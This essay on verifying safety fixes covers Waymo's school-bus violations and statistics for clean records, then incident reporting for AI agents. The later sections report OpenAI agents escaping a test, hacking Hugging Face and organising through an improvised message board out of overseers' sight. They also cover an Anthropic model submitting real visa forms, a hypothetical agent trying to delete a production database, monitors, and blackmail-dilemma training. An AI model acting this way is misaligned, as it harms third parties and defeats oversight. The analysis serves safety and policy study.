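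NHTSA's query is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA said most of the incidents came after the update, but that period lasted almost a year, while the fault had been widespread for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Suppose a fleet had 30 incidents in the nine school weeks before a fix and 40 in the 30 school weeks after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by 60%. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per school bus encountered would have fallen further. NHTSA's statement shows that the violations continued, but without the total, outsiders can't work out whether they became rarer.

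Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". In the autumn of 2025, its cars had averaged 1.5 violations a week in Austin alone. At that rate, they would have committed about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. If the cameras and police there were as active as before, and Waymo drove as much during school hours, the lack of citations means that the rate in Austin must have dropped a great deal.

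But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it and someone then decides to issue one. Waymo could have had no citations since March and still have illegally passed school buses where no camera or officer saw them.

### How long a clean record has to be

Statisticians have a shortcut for judging a record with no failures, called the *rule of three*. If each encounter fails independently with probability *p*, then

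chance of no failures in n encounters = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 encounters without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The same rule works for weeks or miles, as long as the fleet meets the hazard equally often in each.

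A company can use the rule in reverse to decide how long to wait before it believes in a fix.

| Rate before the fix | Clean run that shows the rate has fallen | Clean run that shows it has fallen by at least 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice a week | 1.5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 1.5 times a week, as in Austin | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Once in 10 million miles | 30 million miles | 300 million miles |

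The miles in the middle column are enough only to rule out that a fix did nothing. At two million miles a week, reaching that conclusion for the last row would take 15 weeks, and reaching the stronger one would take almost three years. A company can therefore check fixes for common faults quickly, but it will need other evidence for rare ones.

The company also has to choose in advance when the violation-free period will start. Otherwise, it could wait for a gap that occurred by chance and then announce that the fix worked. If a fix does nothing and violations continue at 1.5 a week, there is still about a 95% chance of at least one two-week stretch without a violation during a 36-week school year.

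A single repeat also doesn't prove that a fix was useless. Austin recorded 19 violations in the roughly 12 weeks up to November 14, and four more by January 23. If about six and a half of those later weeks were school weeks, there would have been around ten violations at the old rate. If the update had changed nothing, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The update probably helped, but it did not end the problem.

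The rule assumes that failures are independent, which is often wrong for cars that share software and streets. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars entered closed freeway lanes on November 9, 2026, three days after Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes. If all three met the same closure, they are closer to one independent failure than to three. Similarly, a hundred cars correctly passing one well-marked closure provide much less evidence that a fix worked than cars correctly passing a hundred different closures.

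### Counting buses instead of miles

NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. That is the right measure of exposure, because only those encounters give a vehicle the chance to pass a bus illegally. Waymo's fleet also drives at night, at weekends and through the summer, when few school buses are running. At the fleet's 2025 pace, ten weeks of school holidays would add 20 million miles to a record with no violations, and almost none of those miles would test the fix.

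Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses in a school week and passes two. To show that a fix has lowered that rate, it would need to meet 1,500 stopped buses in a row without passing one, which would take a week and a half in term time. At a July rate of only 20 buses a week, the same check would take 75 weeks.

Even a count of school-bus encounters can overstate the evidence that a fix worked, because a robotaxi that is third in a queue of stopped cars may have no way past the bus. The Atlanta car came out of a side street, and the Austin car in January faced the bus from the opposite direction. A fix might work for one approach and fail for the other, so Waymo should count them separately. To check the August fault, engineers would want to examine encounters in which the software determined that the car was in the bus's way.

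If the count comes only from the cars, it can miss both encounters and violations. A car that misclassifies a school bus as a delivery lorry will not log an encounter, and if it then drives past, it will not log a violation either. The school district knows where its buses stopped and when their stop arms were out. Matching those records with the positions of Waymo's cars would give a count that does not depend on the cars' perception. The district already had video of the violations, which is the harder half of the data to get.

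### What staged and simulated tests can add

In early December 2025, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. A district official told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations afterwards. Waymo described the session as collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, so the company may never have meant it to prove that a fix worked.

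The parking-lot test could not have proved much. A car that illegally passes one bus in 500 would still have an 82% chance of getting through 100 staged encounters without a mistake. The parking lot also lacked most of what confused the cars on the street, such as impatient drivers behind them and a remote assistant working from another state.

Simulation can supply far more encounters. Engineers can run the old software on the recorded violations to check that it repeats the mistake, and then run the new software on the same scenes. If the old version doesn't repeat the mistake, the simulation is missing whatever caused it, and a pass by the new version is little evidence that the fix works. Engineers can then vary the position of the bus, the timing of its lights and the behaviour of other traffic thousands of times in a day.

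By the rule of three, 30,000 of those runs without a failure would bound the failure rate at about one in 10,000, but only on the simulator's streets. If the runs are all variations on 19 recorded violations, they test those situations thoroughly but provide little evidence about others. A simulation of the driving software alone would also have missed the January 12 violation, because the assistant made the mistake.

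### Restricting the cars first

Waymo restricted where its cars could drive before it had a software remedy for flooded roads. In April 2026, one of its cars detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit but only slowed down, and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flood risk was elevated. It filed the recall on May 6, covering 3,791 vehicles, and told NHTSA that the restrictions were only an interim remedy.

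A restriction is much easier to check than a software fix. Waymo can search its logs for any car that drove on an excluded road in excluded weather, without understanding why the software misjudged the water. The restriction fails only when Waymo doesn't foresee a flood, for example when a water main bursts on a dry day.

Restricting where the cars drive also produces almost no evidence about the software. Cars that avoid flooded roads will have no incidents on them, however badly they would drive there. If a company lifts a restriction after six months without an incident, it has learned only that the restriction worked.

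Waymo could have done something similar in Austin by accepting the district's demand to stay off the road for eight hours a day, including both rush hours. That would have been expensive. There is also a reasonable argument that replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would have made children slightly less safe, if the cars were better than humans around school buses. But in November 2025 Waymo had no long clean record to support that claim, and the possible harm was the death of a child. A sensible compromise would have been to put safety drivers in the cars during school hours. The drivers could have stopped each illegal pass and counted it as a failure. With as many bus encounters as before, two school weeks would have been enough to show whether the rate of illegal passes had fallen.

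Waymo has restricted its cars on freeways, lifted the restriction after an update, and then had to restrict them again. On November 19, 2026, eight days after California's DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering its whole driverless fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month, Waymo was still developing a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways nationwide, as Rivers reported. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo had updated the software before it filed that recall. Like the school-bus fix in December 2025, this fix is installed on every car, but there is no public evidence yet that it works.

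### When to close an incident

A company should write down what would count as success before it releases a fix, when nobody yet knows which standard the fix will meet. For the school buses, reasonable conditions for closing the incident would have been:

- In simulation, the old software repeats the recorded violations and the new software does not.
- Every affected car has the update, and the record of any later violation includes the software version.
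- The fleet has met a set number of stopped buses since a set date, with few enough illegal passes to show that the rate is below a stated target.
- The count includes illegal passes from every cause, including mistakes by remote assistants.
- Someone outside the company, such as the school district, is still looking for violations, and the company has waited for late reports. The Austin district learned of three of its first 19 violations at least four days after they happened.
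- Tests on ordinary driving show that the update has not made anything else worse.

The target rate is the hardest part to agree on. No one can demonstrate a rate of zero, and "better than human drivers" may be too lenient when the company already knows how its cars fail. Returning to the rate before the August release would show that Waymo had undone its own mistake, but a regulator could reasonably ask for a lower one. Waymo's engineers were looking into increased rates of passing buses with the stop arm out, so its cars probably made some of these passes before the release too, although some may have been legal.

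If a fault appears once in 10 million miles, a company can't keep the incident open until it has driven 300 million miles without a recurrence. It could close the incident provisionally, based on simulation and a shorter clean run, while it keeps counting and states in advance what would reopen the case. If Waymo had a rule that any illegal pass by an updated car triggers a new investigation, it would have reopened the school-bus case on December 1, 2025, eleven months before NHTSA opened its query into the remedy.

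## Incident reporting for language models and AI agents

A language model is a program trained on a large collection of writing to produce text. An *agent* is a language model with tools that let it run commands, browse websites or edit files. Waymo builds its driving software, operates the cars and keeps the logs, but with language models different companies often do these jobs. A *developer* such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model, and thousands of deployers run it in their own products. The deployers keep many of the records, so the developer, which can fix the model, may never learn what went wrong.

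### Robotaxi terms and their counterparts

Most of the robotaxi terms have a rough counterpart for language models and agents, but none of them carries over intact.

| Robotaxis | Language models and agents | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety driver | A person who approves an agent's actions | The person may see only a short summary and approve requests out of habit |
| Disengagement | A human override of one action, or the rollback of a whole model | Users also stop agents because they have changed their minds, and a rollback affects every user at once |
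| Crash | Completed harm, such as lost data or a leaked password | No impact marks the moment, and the victim may never connect the harm to the model |
| Near miss | A harmful action that a person or filter stops | Filters also stop many harmless actions |
| Braking event | A command or reply that a filter blocks | Harmfulness has no unit like m/s² |
| Immobilization | An agent that stops halfway through a job | A half-finished change can do a lot of damage or none |
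| Miles | Tasks, sessions or actions | A session can be one question or a day's work |
| Operational design domain | The uses and permissions the developer intended | Deployers can connect the model to almost anything |

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent treats the test database as corrupt and tries to delete and rebuild it. But the settings file contains the address of the production database, which stores live orders. The shop's software pauses every delete command until a person approves it, and an engineer notices the address and rejects the command.

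The engineer did roughly what a safety driver does, with more time to think. On the narrow reading of California's robotaxi rules, this would not be a system failure, because nothing malfunctioned. It is clearly a near miss, but how close it came to serious harm depends on the company. If one engineer in ten would have approved the command without reading it, the chance of losing the database was about 10%. A backup from the night before would have limited the loss to a day's orders. The developer usually can't tell whether such a mistake would be trivial or ruinous at a given company.

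A measure of exposure is also harder to choose for agents than for cars. If an agent runs a million sessions in a month and tries to delete a production database in ten of them, its rate is one in 100,000 sessions. But if only 2,000 sessions gave it permission to delete production data, and all ten attempts came from those, the rate is one in 200. The second figure is the useful one, for the same reason NHTSA asked Waymo about stopped school buses instead of miles. Deployers may be the only ones who know what permissions they granted.

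Deliberate misuse has no close equivalent in the robotaxi record, because passengers rarely try to make a robotaxi crash, whereas some people ask language models for help with crimes. A filter that blocks a request for malware has worked, and counting every blocked request as a near miss would mostly measure how often people ask. A request that gets past one filter before a second one stops it is a better candidate for a near miss.

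Misuse also makes fixes harder to check, because an attacker will look for a way around a new filter, whereas a cyclist doesn't try to defeat a car's software update. The rule of three assumes that future encounters resemble past ones, so a month without a successful attack is weaker evidence that a fix works than a month of correct stops for school buses.

### What developers must report

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on reporting incidents with the most advanced models.

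| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
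| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day deadline. The Illinois deadline comes from Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, which describes the bill as legislators passed it in May 2026. The Illinois starting date is less clear than the table suggests. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates large developers' core duties from January 1, 2028.

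The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires developers to report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
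- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve an AI model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

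The blocked deletion meets none of these definitions. Nobody was hurt and nobody touched the weights. The fourth definition is the closest to a near-miss rule because it is the only one that doesn't require harm. But even if the agent had disguised its command to get it approved, it would have deceived the shop rather than the developer, and a catastrophic risk seems unlikely when only one shop's orders are at stake. The developer would not have had to report the incident even if the deletion had succeeded.

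New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions, so they almost certainly exclude the case too. If so, a 72-hour reporting deadline would not apply to it.

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The blocked deletion led to none of these. A completed deletion might count as serious harm to property, though a company could argue that order records aren't property. If the database belonged to a power grid operator, the case for reporting would be much stronger.

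The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Once signatories learn that their model was involved, they have two days to make a first report about disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm.

Other American laws cover only particular kinds of harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no duty to tell anyone. SB 53 also does not require the shop that ran the agent to report the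 blocked deletion to the developer.

### Who has reported, and who can read it

There are no public figures on how many reports California has received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on January 1, 2027, and shows none filed so far. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because the definition of a reportable incident excludes so much.

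*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that California officials said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold. If attacking another company doesn't count, the law is unlikely to reveal many warnings before a disaster. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to expand the law's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

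OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face. But a European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report about an incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The Act is vague about how severe an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may have read it narrowly.

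Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. This is partly because an unreleased research model did much of the hacking, while the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

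The public can't obtain California's reports through records requests. The state may share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, though officials may first remove what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The annual summary will contain only anonymized totals. Robotaxi companies can redact their federal crash narratives, but rivals can still see that a crash happened, to whom and when. A developer whose agents have the same fault as another company's will learn much less from California's summary.

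SB 53 also has a gap in its penalties. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications

Developers have published more about some incidents than any law required. Two disclosures from 2026 show how much of the learning loop an outsider can complete with this information.

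The first concerns the July attack. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it was measuring how well its models could hack. The models bypassed the controls that separated them from the internet, then broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI attributes the attack to the models' attempts to solve the test, not to any intention of its staff.

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced an attack by unknown AI agents before OpenAI confirmed, on July 21, that the agents were its own. OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, and on June 27, staff linked the board to a separate security incident. But on July 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know the board existed. Agents later used it to organize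 the attack. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) therefore treats the case as a failure of monitoring and governance as well as of containment.

Something similar happened at Cruise, where people who knew the important fact did not pass it to the people who needed it. A taxonomy with a field for organizational causes would list the escape and the lost warning separately, and OpenAI needed to fix both.

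OpenAI responded by centralizing its incident response. It also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and held back a larger training run, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter suggests that the attack was only part of the reason, since the unreleased models were also showing other signs of misalignment, or behaviour their developers don't intend.

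Outsiders have had some opportunity to check OpenAI's account. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems incident in September. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. This suggests that OpenAI still had trouble establishing what its agents had done months earlier, though the incident predates OpenAI's changes and so doesn't show that the changes failed.

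The second disclosure came from Anthropic in October. A model in testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

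The immediate cause is unusually clear, and a test team should expect ordinary faults like it. The timing is more worrying. If Anthropic had noticed the submissions in May, it could have blocked the site well before August, so the process of learning from the incident probably failed at detection. A good check would be to break the practice form on purpose, run the test a few hundred times and see whether any model looks for the real one. Blocking only the State Department's address would be like teaching a car about one road closure, because models could still submit forms on other real sites.

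The EU's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In the United States, a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. That official's definition of "incident" will determine whether a blocked deletion counts as one.

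### Finding incidents in private conversations

A robotaxi crash usually leaves visible damage and often has a witness. But if a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the person may get worse without ever suspecting the advice, and nobody else will have seen the conversation. Developers therefore have to search for such harm in conversations, some of which customers have good reasons to keep private.

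OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users who become unhappy, and to assess whether the chatbot's behaviour could have caused the change. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in conversations where the user became unhappy.

A user growing unhappy is a useful but weak signal of misbehaviour. If one in 1,000 ordinary conversations contains misbehaviour, two in 1,000 of those where the user grows unhappy would, and a reviewer would have to read 500 of them to find each case. An AI reviewer makes that practical. The method is much worse at finding misbehaviour that users like. In 2025, OpenAI had to roll back an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the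 flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those users were presumably not growing unhappy, at least at first.

Agents are easier to monitor because they leave a record of commands. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions, including before or after destructive changes. The system can stop the conversation, but the agent doesn't wait for the review. Deleting a database can take less than a second, so the monitor might flag the problem after the orders were gone. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and recommends human approval for consequential actions. In the shop's case, the approval step prevented the harm, and a monitor would mainly have helped the developer find out what happened.

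### Sharing near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm, a definition that would include the blocked deletion. The paper draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

The most detailed recent proposal is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026. It would make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of more serious incidents, follow-up to ensure companies make their fixes, and pilots of a *safe harbor*, a legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.

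GovAI also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. Robotaxis hardly have this problem, because a cyclist can read the name on the car. Hugging Face knew only that some AI agents had attacked it, and a victim can't ask for the logs without knowing who the developer is.

If agents take 100 million actions a day and a filter blocks one in 10,000, a rule covering every blocked action would produce 10,000 reports a day, most of them trivial. Tiers would help, as they would for braking events, with individual reports only for cases where an agent tried to do something irreversible that its user had not authorized and a single safeguard stopped it. These criteria would include the blocked deletion but exclude a harmless command that matched a suspicious pattern.

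Near-miss reports can also be dangerous to share. A report on how someone got past a filter could show others how to do the same, whereas a report on how a car missed a cyclist is of little use to a criminal. SB 53 justifies its secrecy partly on these grounds. This risk is a good reason to delay or restrict the details of an attack, but a weak reason to withhold a report that an agent confused two databases.

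Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the large developers that have already agreed to privately share information about exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how they use the agreement. An ordinary mistake like the shop's probably falls outside all three categories, even though other developers' agents may make it too.

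Under a safe harbor, a company could keep reporting a known fault instead of fixing it, so the safe harbor needs the same exception as immunity for robotaxi companies. It would also do little for *open models*, which anyone can download, because their developers receive no logs from people who run them on their own computers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that reaches beyond the largest developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Deployers and victims would have to supply much of this reporting, and small businesses have less time for it than a company like Waymo.

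Employees who report risks also need protection. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they have done about it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

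But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a series of attempted deletions would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of legal violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

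### Retraining on incidents, and replaying them

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes suggested that a fix can teach a system to handle one case without teaching it to handle similar ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found the same problem in language models, with much better data. They studied a test that puts Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas as an agent. The test gives Claude a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

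The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried examples in which it also explained its values, and finally conversations in which the assistant advised a person facing the dilemma.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
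| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two versions did equally well on the test. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best on an audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The test was no longer a reliable way to detect misbehaviour in models trained on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

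The quality of the explanations mattered. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1% to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A developer with a file of blocked deletions should therefore include quite different incidents in the held-out set, such as an agent emailing the wrong customer list. The evidence for this is limited because the dilemmas were fictional, the models were fairly old, and the shop's agent made a factual mistake about an address rather than an unethical choice. Teaching the agent better values might not help, but teaching it to check what it is about to delete probably would.

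Developers can reproduce incidents much more easily than robotaxi companies can, because an agent's session consists mostly of text and commands. Engineers can copy the shop's files into an isolated computer and run the task again, without guessing how a lorry driver would have reacted. Suppose the old model tries to delete the production database in 40 of 1,000 replays, and the new one in none. By the rule of three, the new model's rate in that situation is below about 0.3%, and the whole check might take an afternoon.

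Replay works less well when the result depends on the outside world, as it did when the practice visa form failed to load. A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the publication of their main test, so that the training data could not have included descriptions of it. Publicly described incidents may enter later models' training data, which is another reason to keep some private for testing.

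Engineers also need the right records. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. In the shop's case, however, the developer may have only the agent's commands, while the shop has the settings file with the wrong address. Without that file, engineers who replay the incident might see the agent correctly delete a test database and find no fault.
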